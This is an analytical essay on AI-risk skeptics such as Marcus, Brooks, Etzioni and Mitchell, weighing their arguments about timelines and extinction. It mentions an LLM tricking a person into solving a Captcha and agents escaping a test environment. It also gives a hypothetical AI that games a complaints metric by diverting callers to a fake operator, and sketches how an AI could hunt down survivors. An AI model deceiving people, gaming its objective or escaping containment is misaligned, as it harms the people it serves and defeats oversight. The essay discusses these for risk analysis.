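In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (March 2023), Marcus called the danger from unreliable but widely used systems "MAI risk", for mediocre AI. He argued that power matters more than intelligence and often comes down to access, since a single idiot with the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world. LLMs did little damage as laboratory curiosities, but by 2023 criminals knew about them, and Adept had just raised $350 million to let them operate almost any software. OpenAI had also observed an LLM trick a person into solving a Captcha, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots. Marcus thought terrorists using LLMs and mass propaganda might cause a nuclear war or deliberately spread a pathogen worse than Covid.

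On this view, harm grows as more people use AI and give it more access, and both can happen before AGI. If AGI arrives later, the danger could even last longer. In the p(doom) post, Marcus worried more about mediocre AI running military strategy than about AI "so smart it could catch its own errors".

The timeline therefore affects the risk of catastrophe less than the risk of extinction. The figures below are a made-up example for someone who sees a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2040.

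| | Risk by 2040 without human-level AI | Risk by 2040 with it | Overall risk | Overall risk if arrival became certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 8% | 12% | 8.8% | 12% |
| Extinction | 0.1% | 2% | 0.48% | 2% |

If this person became certain that human-level AI would arrive by 2040, their extinction estimate would rise more than fourfold, but their catastrophe estimate would rise by only about a third. If they became certain that it would not arrive by then, their catastrophe estimate would fall only from 8.8% to 8%.

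Hundreds of millions of people have used LLMs since late 2022, and nothing close to 80 million deaths has followed. That is weak evidence against Marcus, because even if the chance of a catastrophe were 1% a year, four years without one would be about 96% likely. In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (October 2026), Marcus listed the damage he had seen, including phishing, disinformation, surveillance and a wave of hacks that some people called "Black October". He conceded that the effects on jobs had been more modest than some had expected.

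If AI helped the hackers, the attacks support his point about access, but "mediocre" is the wrong word for a system that can find flaws in well-tested software. AI can be dangerous without being AGI, either because it is unreliable or because it is very good at one thing.

### A late date as a reason to start early

In late 2024, the journalist Casey Newton wrote that Marcus thought superintelligence might never arrive. Marcus replied in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* that he always says AGI "will come, just not soon". He expects it to need new ideas, and probably hybrid systems that use LLMs as one tool among many.

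Marcus's best-known bets are against AGI arriving soon. Elon Musk had said he would be surprised not to see AGI by 2029, and in an open letter in May 2022 Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it wouldn't arrive by then. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis proposed five tests, including understanding a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and turning mathematicians' written proofs into a form a computer can check. Musk would have won if AI passed three of them, but he didn't take the bet. In December 2024 Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would not be able to do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027.

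The mathematical advances of 2026 left Marcus less certain about one kind of AI progress. After OpenAI released a large set of results in October, Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, wrote that the new system "could be a legitimate step toward AGI", or could be a clever use of proof-checking software and synthetic data that would not work outside fields where a computer can verify the answers. He said OpenAI had disclosed too little for anyone to tell. But in November, Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, still complained that LLMs in general were unreliable and unprofitable.

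Ng argued that safety work could wait because advanced AI was far off, but Marcus drew the opposite conclusion. In his reply to Newton, he said he would bet a lot on LLMs reaching diminishing returns but "wouldn't bet the entire species on it". Even a 5% chance that he was wrong would justify preparing immediately. He added that global treaties tend to take a decade. By Russell's rule, if AGI might arrive in ten years, governments should already be working on a treaty that will take ten years to complete.

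### Why he thought extinction unlikely

Marcus told AFP in June 2023 that he was not very concerned about extinction, "at least for now, because the scenarios are not that concrete", as Jammot reported in *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (2023).

Marcus puts less weight on this argument than Ng does. In the p(doom) post, he wrote that his failure to think of a compelling scenario while sitting on his couch "doesn't mean it won't happen". He added that arguments from a lack of imagination have a poor record, since some people once couldn't imagine heavier-than-air aircraft and others couldn't imagine nuclear weapons.

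Marcus also rejects LeCun's argument that people would set the agenda for machines smarter than themselves, much as leaders do for brilliant staff. He called this circular, since everybody would like to build a highly intelligent assistant with no wish to dominate, but the question is whether anyone can. He wrote that "we haven't a clue" whether superintelligent machines would try to dominate people.

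His main positive reason for doubting extinction is therefore that humans are resilient. People are resourceful, genetically diverse and spread across the planet. Covid came nowhere near killing everyone, and he doubts that even a nuclear war would reach every part of the Earth.

Simple arithmetic supports him. If a disaster strikes 1,000 isolated communities, each with an independent 1% chance of surviving, the chance that all of them die is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. Extinction is very unlikely even though each community is almost certain to die.

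That result assumes that each community's survival is independent of the others'. Plagues and wars leave survivors partly because nothing searches for them. An AI trying to kill everyone could search, and a method that found one community would probably find the others. If the AI had a 5% chance of having a method that worked everywhere, the chance of extinction would be at least 5%, however many communities there were. Marcus's argument is therefore much stronger for accidents and ordinary terrorists than for a capable AI trying to kill everyone.

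Resilience is also weak evidence against a permanent loss of control. Billions of people could survive but never be able to remove an AI, or a small group that owned one, from power. Many researchers would call that an existential catastrophe.

### The debate with Liron Shapira

In May 2025 Marcus debated Liron Shapira, an entrepreneur who hosts the podcast Doom Debates. *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira* (Doom Debates, 2025) describes the question as whether p(doom) is about 50% or less than 1%. They discussed timelines, whether superintelligence is real, "Humanity's Immune System" and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly builds better versions of itself.

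Marcus summarised his argument two months later in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*. Catastrophe had seemed likely to him, but literal extinction "vanishingly unlikely", because humans are diverse and resourceful and he believed AI would not be malicious, "at least any time soon". He thought many extinction scenarios were contrived, such as Nick Bostrom's story of a superintelligence that turns everything, including people, into paper clips. He had also criticised a scenario that put AGI in 2027. He mainly feared that people would misuse AI, but he thought others could eventually stop someone who made a biological weapon at home, perhaps after much damage.

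Marcus doubts the timing of superintelligence and self-improvement more than their possibility. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, he wrote that he did not see rapid, radical self-improvement "as an immediate possibility" and did not know when such machines would come. By 2026 he was saying that superintelligence will presumably exist eventually.

His disagreement with Shapira is therefore mostly not about whether advanced AI will ever arrive. If Marcus thought AGI had only a 50% chance of arriving within the hundred years he uses for p(doom), while Shapira was certain it would, that would explain a factor of two. Their estimates differ by a factor of more than 50, so timelines would account for less than a fifth of the gap on a log scale. Timelines could account for much more if p(doom) covered only the next ten or twenty years.

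Shapira (2026) has since set out the case for expecting extinction in three claims: godlike superintelligence is coming soon, people will fail to align the first such systems, and the outcome would be lethal even if they succeeded. Only the first claim is about timing. The second implies that humanity would face an opponent with its own aims, unlike Covid. If the third is right, people could not count on aligned AIs to protect them, which removes one obvious form of resilience.

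In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) give a further reason to doubt that people could defend themselves. They expect superintelligence to surpass people in military and scientific ability as well as in economic output. Humanity has survived many disasters, but this would be the first time it faced an opponent more capable than itself. They see no reason for progress to stop at the human level, and they point out that AI went within a year from never winning a Go match against the weakest professionals to never losing one to the strongest.

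In *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, the physicist Kaveh (2026) argues that such comparisons mislead because the physical world is not a board game. Kaveh accepts that superintelligence is possible, but says it would still have to haul enormous amounts of material around the world to build a machine civilisation, and prepare a simultaneous global attack without anyone noticing. These are good reasons to expect extinction to take longer than a clever plan implies. They are weaker if people have already built the factories and robots and put an AI in charge of them, which is the possibility that changed Marcus's estimate.

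### From under 1% to 3%

In July 2025 Marcus raised his estimate to "maybe 3%", after a few days of news about Musk and his AI company, xAI. At the launch of the Grok 4 model, Musk said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that if it wasn't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". Grok then produced antisemitic and violent messages for days. Marcus took the company's explanation as a sign that a few small changes could have large effects nobody had predicted, and he inferred that xAI was trying to align its models by trial and error. The US Defense Department had also begun using Grok, and Musk hoped to build tens of billions of robots.

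Marcus listed 11 things that somebody might need "to really screw up the planet". Nine are attributes of a person, such as influence over governments and the flow of information, devoted followers, impulsiveness and at least a reckless indifference to humanity. The other two are AI that has a great deal of power but is "not necessarily very smart", and poor control over that AI. He thought Musk fitted the description and that almost no regulation restrained him.

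None of this brought AGI any closer, and Marcus still described Grok as "a long way from AGI". His estimate had at least tripled because he thought less of the people in charge of AI and of the rules they worked under. Since the estimate rose without the date moving, a late arrival date can't be the only thing keeping it low. His new scenario also uses AI much weaker than AGI, so the risk of extinction need not all come from AGI.

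Marcus's timeline still had some influence on his estimate. To explain why he went no higher than 3%, he said that Grok was hardly smart enough to plan world domination, that Musk had almost no chance of building a billion robots in the 2020s, and that "we still have time" to prepare. The same recklessness would presumably have worried him more if Grok had been close to AGI. His estimate also changed easily, since one company's bad week tripled it.

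Marcus's estimate of 3% was much closer to those of the worried researchers than to Ng's. It was about a third of Hinton's lowest figure, 10%, but 300,000 times Ng's figure of one in 10 million. The comparison with Ng is rough, because Ng considered only an AI that goes rogue, whereas Marcus also included a reckless owner.

In October 2026, Marcus was still alarmed by people's conduct. Musk had posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader", comparing humanity to the small program that starts a larger one. In a reply reproduced in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026), Marcus called it terrifying that the world's richest man was "ready to replace humans with machines".

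### What he says about an early arrival

Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that AI might wipe out humanity within five years. In *Two dire warnings, one from Terence Tao*, Marcus (2026) disagreed about the timing and thought Coxon exaggerated what AI was likely to do soon. But he found Coxon's account of the thinking inside the two companies plausible and disconcerting.

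A day later, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) made an objection that doesn't depend on timing. He said that machines are not superintelligent yet and that he doesn't believe they are trying to take over, or will any time soon. But even if they were superintelligent and trying to take over, and nobody could unplug them, he argued, someone would still have to explain how they would kill every human. He had never seen anyone do this with "nuance and sophistication". He thought the best attempt was in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but he found that explanation weak and unconvincing.

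The objection would apply just as well if superintelligence arrived next year, so it is the clearest sign that his doubts about extinction don't rest only on superintelligence being far off. It is also a version of the argument from lack of imagination that he criticised in 2023. A detailed account of the logistics, like Kaveh's, is better evidence because it identifies obstacles that any plan would have to overcome.

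Marcus would worry more about catastrophe if AGI came early. He wrote in 2024 that if it "dropped tomorrow", he seriously doubted that society would be ready. He could then no longer say that there was time to prepare, or that malicious AI was a long way off. He also lacks LeCun's hope that a better design will make advanced AI controllable, and Ng's confidence in how well LLMs already behave. In the 2025 post he called the idea of aligning AI through training data "a mess".

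People would still be resilient if AGI arrived early, and in one respect more so. An AGI in 2027 would have few robots to command and would depend on people to run its power stations and chip factories, whereas by 2050 billions of robots might already be at work. If access matters as much as Marcus believes, a later date gives people more time to prepare, but also more time to hand machines the physical power an AI would need to kill everyone.

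## Rodney Brooks and Oren Etzioni: distance as the stated reason

LeCun, Ng and Marcus all say that advanced AI is far off, but many of their reasons for doubting that it will cause extinction would still apply if it arrived soon. In the mid-2010s, by contrast, Rodney Brooks and Oren Etzioni told the public not to worry about superintelligence, and their main reason was that it was a very long way off. Brooks is a roboticist who ran a large computing laboratory at MIT and co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Etzioni is a computer scientist who was chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI.

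### Centuries away

In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, an essay republished by Robohub in 2014, Brooks wrote that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He listed what such an AI would need: intentions of its own, a direct understanding of the world, hands or tools better than ours, and enough insight into people to outwit them. He argued that deep learning, the method behind the advances of the time, didn't give machines goals or wants. He thought the Roomba perhaps had more volition than any other robot, and it didn't know that humans existed. He expected each missing ability to be much harder to achieve than landing a winged aircraft on a branch, which engineers had only just managed after a century of flight.

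Brooks made the same connection when Martin Ford interviewed him. He said nobody had built anything nearly as good as an insect, "so I'm not afraid of superintelligence showing up anytime ...".

This is close to the position of Skeptic X, the imaginary forecaster who thinks advanced AI is unlikely this century but would be dangerous if it came. In his 2014 essay, Brooks listed the abilities a machine would need before it could be "successfully malevolent". He did not write that a machine with all of them would be safe. He gave a reason to think advanced AI is unlikely to arrive for a long time, but said very little about how dangerous it would be if it did.

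Brooks was also less certain about the date than "centuries" suggests. He cited a study of 95 predictions of human-level AI, which found no difference between experts and non-experts and a strong tendency to put the date 15 to 25 years ahead. He concluded that "no one knows, they just guess". That is a good reason to distrust confident late dates as well as confident early ones. If the date is as uncertain as he said, a forecaster should give some probability to the next few decades. A 10% chance of arrival by 2050, combined with Skeptic X's conditional risk of 20%, gives an overall risk of 2%, which is too high for worrying to be "an immense waste of time".

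His list of requirements may also be too long. Russell's coffee robot could harm somebody without any ill will, and an AI could attack computer networks without hands. If a dangerous machine doesn't need every ability on the list, it could arrive well before one that has them all. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, praised Brooks for dispelling myths about current AI. But it complained that the wider argument had become a vote on what people associate with the word "AI", instead of a debate about the claims in the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

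### Grumpy machines first

Brooks (2017) added a second argument in the long version of an essay known as *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*. He still thought AGI was possible in principle and much further away than other commentators believed. He also criticised people who imagine a single superintelligence dropped into today's world, as in a film. He argued that before anyone built an evil superintelligence, people would have met arrogant machines, then annoying ones, then grumpy ones, and then belligerent ones that were somewhat less intelligent than the superintelligence. "We will change our world along the way," he wrote, though he allowed that there might be challenges.

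The claim about timing lowers the chance of arrival, and the claim about adapting lowers the conditional risk. Adapting depends on the time between one kind of machine and the next, regardless of when the last kind arrives. Suppose people need two years to respond to each new kind, and four steps separate the arrogant machine from the evil one. If each step takes 20 years, people will have dealt with each kind long before the next appears. If each takes six months, the evil machine will arrive just as they finish dealing with the arrogant one.

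Brooks expects every step to be slow, so for him the two claims support each other. Someone who came to expect fast progress would have to give up the first claim and much of the second. The argument also depends on faults being visible in the earlier machines, as does LeCun's argument from gradual progress.

Three other arguments in the essay depend less on the date. Brooks called it "just plain dumb" to imagine a program clever enough to subvert human society to make paper clips but unable to understand that it was causing people problems. Like Ng's experiment with GPT-4, this mainly addresses the fear of a machine that misunderstands its instructions. Brooks also pointed out that people have lived with horses for thousands of years without proving a single theorem about them, even though horses are stronger than people and have their own desires. Horses have never been more intelligent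 than their owners, however, so the comparison doesn't cover machines that are more intelligent than people.

His argument about equipment is better. Factories were still running Windows 3.0, American nuclear missiles still relied on floppy disks, and Brooks expected people to be "in the loop worrying about physical wiring for decades to come". If advanced AI arrived next year, factories would be much the same, so old equipment would still be an obstacle, at least for a while. It would do little to stop an attack made entirely in software.

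Human-level AI within five years would therefore weaken Brooks's case more than that of any other skeptic considered so far. He would have been wrong about the date, and there would have been little time to learn from the arrogant and grumpy machines.

### Eight years of dated predictions

Brooks is unusual in having put dates on his skepticism. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, judged that they had held up well but were "a little too optimistic" overall. He updated them again in mid-2026. These are the ones that bear most on human-level AI:

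| Prediction made in 2018 | Date given | Brooks's assessment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A new "next big thing" in AI after deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Correct: LLMs, in 2023 |
| Widely used conversational agents that keep track of long-term context | 2025 | Too optimistic |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 to 2040 | Very slow progress |
| An AI system with an ongoing existence, at the level of a mouse | Not before 2030 | Still open |
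| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | Not before 2048 | Still open |
| A robot that understands the existence of humans as a six-year-old does | Not before 2050 | Still open |

Brooks's record deserves respect because he made these predictions when many companies were promising much more. But a "no earlier than" forecast is right whenever progress is slow, so it tests only whether he was too pessimistic about the pace of progress. None of the predictions is about extinction or gives a date for AGI, and hardly any concern the skills in which AI has advanced most.

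One of those skills, understanding code, was important to his case. In 2017 Brooks argued that AI was nowhere near improving itself, because no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. In January 2026 he wrote that coding assistants had made "real progress", though in a narrow field. AI agents now carry out long programming tasks with little supervision. His dates for the dog and the six-year-old may still prove right, but his 2017 evidence against self-improving AI no longer holds.

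Brooks has not shortened his timeline in response. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), he wrote that a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, that software then typically takes 20 years or more to spread, and that a technology needs over 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the economy. When a reader asked whether generative AI was shortening these cycles, he replied that the reader was making the "this time is different" mistake.

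Brooks's view of extinction risk doesn't seem to have changed either. Since his estimate of when advanced AI will arrive hasn't changed, this doesn't show whether his view depends on it. He wants controls on the systems people use now. He predicts that LLMs will need many mechanisms "to keep them boxed in", and Robust AI's *The Myth Buster*, which presents a Newsweek interview with him, reports his view that people must retain agency over machines. But he was describing LLMs as unreliable products that make things up, not as a threat to humanity's survival.

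### From "more than 25 years" to "not a threat"

Etzioni tried to settle the matter with a poll. In March 2016 the AI association AAAI sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, researchers it honours for significant and sustained contributions to the field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 of them (41%) replied. The survey quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at nearly everything, from science to dealing with people. Its only question was, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

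| Answer | Share | Number of Fellows | What the answer implies about the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 | – |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 | Any level of risk, possibly before 2041 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 | Little risk before 2041, any level afterwards |
| Never | 25% | 20 | No risk from superintelligence |

Etzioni reported the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, and the headline was that experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. To reach that conclusion, he counted both "more than 25 years away" and "never" as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", which together made up 92.5% of the answers. He then inferred that people who gave those answers do not regard superintelligence as a threat.

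The first step groups very different forecasts together. One Fellow commented, "Centuries most likely. But not never," according to BioEdge. A Fellow who expected superintelligence in 2042 would have had to tick the same box, "more than 25 years". The second step is valid only if dangers more than 25 years away don't count. Someone who was sure that superintelligence would come in 2060, and thought it had a 20% chance of killing everyone, would also have ticked that box.

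Stuart Russell had given that answer. He and Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, replied to Etzioni that November in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that the poll had included no question about a threat to humanity, and wrote that Etzioni's headline could just as well have been "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". Bostrom's case did not depend on an early date either. He had written that his book was not based on the assumption that a breakthrough was near, and that the experts in his own surveys put too little probability on late dates.

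In Bostrom's survey, which had asked about risk, more than half of the respondents among the 100 most cited AI researchers gave at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or an existential catastrophe. Dafoe and Russell also noted that more than half of Bostrom's respondents thought it would take over 25 years to reach a 50% chance of human-level AI. If both figures describe the same group, some of its members must have expected a late date and still been substantially worried. Because "on balance bad" covers outcomes much milder than extinction, the 15% is not an estimate of extinction risk.

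Dafoe and Russell argued that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. Similarly, Russell's asteroid would be a danger decades before it struck. Both comparisons show that something isn't harmless just because it is far off, but they can't show that superintelligence is harmful. Everyone already agrees that a large asteroid would be harmful, while the danger from superintelligence is disputed.

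Dafoe and Russell also warned against relying on late dates. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Eminent experts can be badly wrong about timing, though one case doesn't show how often that happens.

In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said the key point of his article was that scientists should use data to assess claims about AI risk. He did not explain how answers about dates could provide data about risk.

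His poll did support calm about the near future. None of the 80 Fellows expected superintelligence within ten years, and by March 2026 nobody had built a system that met Bostrom's definition.

### When waiting makes sense

Distance can also be a good reason to postpone work, even on a serious danger. People who work on safety later will know more about the machines they have to make safe. A team that designed safeguards in 2016 for the game-playing programs then in the news might have found a few years later that many of those safeguards didn't suit LLMs.

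Suppose a safety project has a 10% chance of suiting the eventual design if it starts now, and a 50% chance if it starts in 20 years. Suppose also that advanced AI has a 20% chance of arriving before the later project can finish. Waiting then gives a 0.8 × 50% = 40% chance of useful results, four times the chance from starting now.

But not all preparation can wait. *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence…"* argued, as Russell had, that preparation might take many years and should begin early. A reader added in the discussion below it that researchers also need to find out which routes to AGI would lead to a design that people can use safely. That knowledge is useful only if it comes long before the field settles on a route. The case for waiting therefore supports a small early effort that grows as the technology becomes clearer.

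### Etzioni's canaries

The critic was replying to a 2020 article in which Etzioni proposed a way to decide when to stop waiting. Etzioni listed "canaries", named after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. Each was an ability AI lacked whose appearance would be an early warning of human-level AI. He left out victories at games such as Go because he thought most of the credit belonged to the people who had framed the problem. He also left out the full Turing test, in which a machine passes for human in conversation, because success would mean human-level AI had already arrived.

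| Warning sign | What Etzioni asked for | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | A substantive conversation on a rich topic | Has appeared |
| Self-driving cars | Driving at a human level, including in unusual situations | Partly |
| Learning problems | AI that decides what to learn, sets its own targets and gathers its own data | Partly |
| AI doctors | Ability close to a human doctor's across many tasks and unexpected circumstances | Not clearly |

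The first is the easiest to judge. In 2020 Etzioni told Amazon's Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his bag because it was too large, and Alexa couldn't tell what "it" referred to. He wrote that an AI with this problem was hardly poised to take over the world. LLMs can now discuss almost any subject at length. Even Brooks wrote in his scorecard that their performance "pushes way past the old comparisons", though it was not consistent.

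Driverless taxis are a harder case. Waymo, the leading American service, operated in five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, but it cut back its freeway driving in May 2026 after several safety incidents. Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, objected that people still give its cars instructions remotely when they get confused. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, so many cars requested human confirmation at once that they blocked junctions. A human driver would have treated each junction as a four-way stop, so by Etzioni's standard this sign has not fully appeared.

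Etzioni illustrated the sign about learning with a person who decides to learn to drive, chooses to practise parallel parking, notices which attempts went wrong and uses an instructor's advice. Today's coding agents do some of this when they test their own programs and correct the failures. But a person usually sets the overall task, and Brooks argues that LLMs still need a lasting memory of events and probably a way to keep updating what they have learned. Better dialogue makes it easier for an AI doctor to interview a patient, but Etzioni asked for much more than that.

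One clear sign and two partial ones matter because Etzioni was calm only as long as such signs were absent. He quoted Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars and added, "Until the canaries start dying, he is entirely correct." By that rule, the comparison stopped being entirely correct some time after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

Etzioni had also promised that once a canary collapsed, there would be "ample time before the emergence of human-level AI" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. His critic thought this contradicted the idea that a collapsed canary means human-level AI is getting close. Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI could replace a company's research staff during 2027, about five years from late 2022. Ege Erdil's median date for the automation of remote work is 2045, more than 20 years from then. If a global treaty takes a decade, as Marcus says,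 five years is not enough.

The critic compared the policy to refusing to fund pandemic preparations until a local outbreak is spreading. A sign is useful only if it comes early enough to act on. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) kept Etzioni's metaphor but proposed a more systematic way to choose the signs, based on expert judgement.

Etzioni didn't think the severity of a very unlikely disaster was a good reason to plan for it before any sign appeared. He thought this reasoning was a modern version of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal hell is a reason to live as a Christian. The objection is fair against someone who relies on a one in a trillion chance, but six of the 80 Fellows in his own poll expected superintelligence within 10 to 25 years, and people buy insurance against house fires that are much less likely than that.

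### Etzioni's view in 2026

In October 2026 Etzioni debated Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who warns of extinction from AI. Etzioni (2026), in *Etzioni on AI*, called Tegmark a "doomer" and wrote that they disagreed about whether the escape of OpenAI's agents from a test environment that summer was rogue AI or human error. They agreed that companies can't be left to regulate themselves, and that AI systems should get only the access they need.

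Etzioni already supported regulation by 2017, when Brooks praised an article of his that proposed rules for the use of AI but rejected the idea that it was an existential threat. His agreement about access is a clearer sign of change, because in 2020 he thought the design of off-switches could wait for a warning sign, and he now supports a restriction on systems people already use. That suggests he takes present dangers more seriously, though not that he now thinks extinction is likely.

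Etzioni has never relied on distance alone. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quoted his argument that the popular dystopian vision is wrong because "it equates intelligence with autonomy". In a 2016 interview with GeekWire, he called existential risk "just way overblown" and pointed out that AI systems had only ever done narrow tasks. He said self-driving cars were not going to band together and take over the White House.

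The distinction between intelligence and autonomy would hold whenever advanced AI arrived, but it is reassuring only while people build intelligent systems that don't act independently. Companies now sell agents for their ability to act independently. Limiting an agent's access can restore some of the separation that Etzioni once expected to exist anyway, but only if the people who deploy the agent choose to do so.

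## Melanie Mitchell and Michael Jordan: doubts about superintelligence itself

A quarter of the Fellows in Etzioni's poll said superintelligence would never arrive. Some may have thought it too hard to build. Melanie Mitchell and Michael Jordan doubt that the idea itself makes sense. Mitchell is a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems. Jordan is a pioneer of machine learning and an emeritus professor at Berkeley who now works in Paris at Inria, France's national computer science institute.

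### The foolish climate controller

Stuart Russell asked what would happen if a superintelligent system, told to restore carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels, decided to do so by reducing the human population to zero. Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, a *New York Times* essay, replied that such a machine makes little sense, because it would surpass every human in general wisdom and social skills yet lack the common sense to see why people wanted less carbon dioxide.

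Mitchell based this on human intelligence, which she described as a strongly integrated system whose emotions, desires and sense of self can't easily be separated from the rest. She expects a generally intelligent machine to be similar. Its goals would develop with the rest of its mind as it lived in human society, rather than being inserted by engineers, and its "common sense, values and social judgment" would restrain how it pursued them.

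She also doubted that a machine could combine the breadth of a human mind with the speed and precision of a computer. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter asked whether a thinking computer could add fast, and answered, "perhaps not". Our neurons do elaborate calculations, but we can't use them to add up a grocery bill. Mitchell suspected that many apparent defects of human thought are part of what makes us generally intelligent, but wrote that she couldn't prove it.

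LLMs partly support Hofstadter's view. Early ones were poor at arithmetic, even though they ran on hardware built for it. But developers later connected them to calculators and let them run code they had written. A limit on the part of a system that "thinks" therefore need not limit the whole system.

### A mayor, some potholes and three plans

The opposing view, which Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Mitchell discussed the thesis in a 2022 Quanta Magazine article, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, and wrote that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of an intelligence that has no goals until somebody gives it some.

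An example with invented numbers shows what each side gets right. A mayor asks an AI to reduce complaints about potholes, and the AI considers three plans.

| Plan | Fall in complaints that a naive machine expects | Fall that would really follow | Would the mayor approve, knowing everything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the roads | 60% | 60% | Yes |
| Disconnect the complaints line | 100% | 5%, because staff notice and reconnect it | No |
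| Divert callers to a convincing fake operator | Does not think of it | 95% | No |

A naive machine disconnects the line, and the staff catch it within a day. Mitchell's criticism applies well to this machine, because anything that understands people so poorly is not superintelligent and is unlikely to take over even a town.

Two machines that understand people well and know exactly the same things can still act differently if they rank plans differently. Both know that the mayor wants smoother roads and that staff would notice a dead phone line. The machine that ranks plans by what the mayor would approve of repairs the roads, while the one that ranks them by the number of complaints sets up the fake operator, which it can do only because it understands people so well.

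The usual reply to Mitchell is that an AI can understand what we mean without wanting to do it. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes this as a difference between knowledge and goals. Similarly, a successful fraudster understands what the victim wants but doesn't aim to provide it.

Mitchell could object that the example assumes what it is meant to prove, because it gives the machine a separate rule for ranking plans. Simple programs do have such a rule. If a programmer reverses the scoring in a chess program, it will use the same search to lose. No one knows whether a generally intelligent system's goals can be separated from its reasoning as easily. Mitchell's evidence comes from humans, and it is mixed. People absorb values from the society they grow up in, but highly intelligent people have also served murderous causes.

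But the orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that one defence of it argues only against an extreme alternative, that all superintelligences designed by humans would share a small set of goals. Mitchell doesn't need to go that far, since she could accept that a foolish superintelligence is possible and still think it unlikely, on the grounds that machines that learn from human culture will usually pick up humanlike aims. That would justify rating the conditional risk low, but not zero.

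If, as Mitchell argues, engineers can't insert goals into a general intelligence, they can't insert good ones either. People brought up in the same culture turn out very differently, so a developer who could only "raise" a machine would have much less control over it than LeCun expects his guardrails to provide.

The LessWrong essay grants that Mitchell is partly right. If an AI already has a good concept of human flourishing, developers may be able to direct its motivation towards that concept, which should be easier than writing out a definition. They would have to pause training after the AI learned the concept but before it became too capable to control. That might work if abilities grow gradually, which the essay expects below the human level.

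### The Munk Debate

Mitchell has twice defended her view in the Munk Debates, a Canadian series. In 2021 she debated Russell, who argued that the pursuit of "true AI" is among the greatest existential risks people now face, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021). *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, a commentary on that debate, suggests that Russell used "intelligent" to mean able to steer the future towards many kinds of goals, while Mitchell meant something closer to helpful. If so, their disagreement may have been more about the meaning of the word than about machines.

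The better-known debate, in Toronto on 22 June 2023, was on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat." Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for it, and Mitchell and LeCun argued against it. Mitchell used Russell's climate controller as an example of what she called the fallacy of dumb superintelligence, while LeCun argued mainly that engineers would keep AI under control.

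| | For the motion | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 67% | 33% |
| After the debate | 64% | 36% |

Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing towards Mitchell and LeCun, who won because the series judges a debate by which side gains support. The result is weak evidence, however. Von Wendt (2023) reported in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* that the voting system broke down at the end and the audience voted later by email. Nobody knows how many replied, but if 500 people did, chance alone could easily move the result by four points.

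Munk Debates reported in a news item (2023) that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions, but 3% was the net swing, which doesn't show how many people changed their minds. If 10% had moved one way and 7% the other, the net swing would have been the same. Before the debate, 92% had said they were willing to change their minds.

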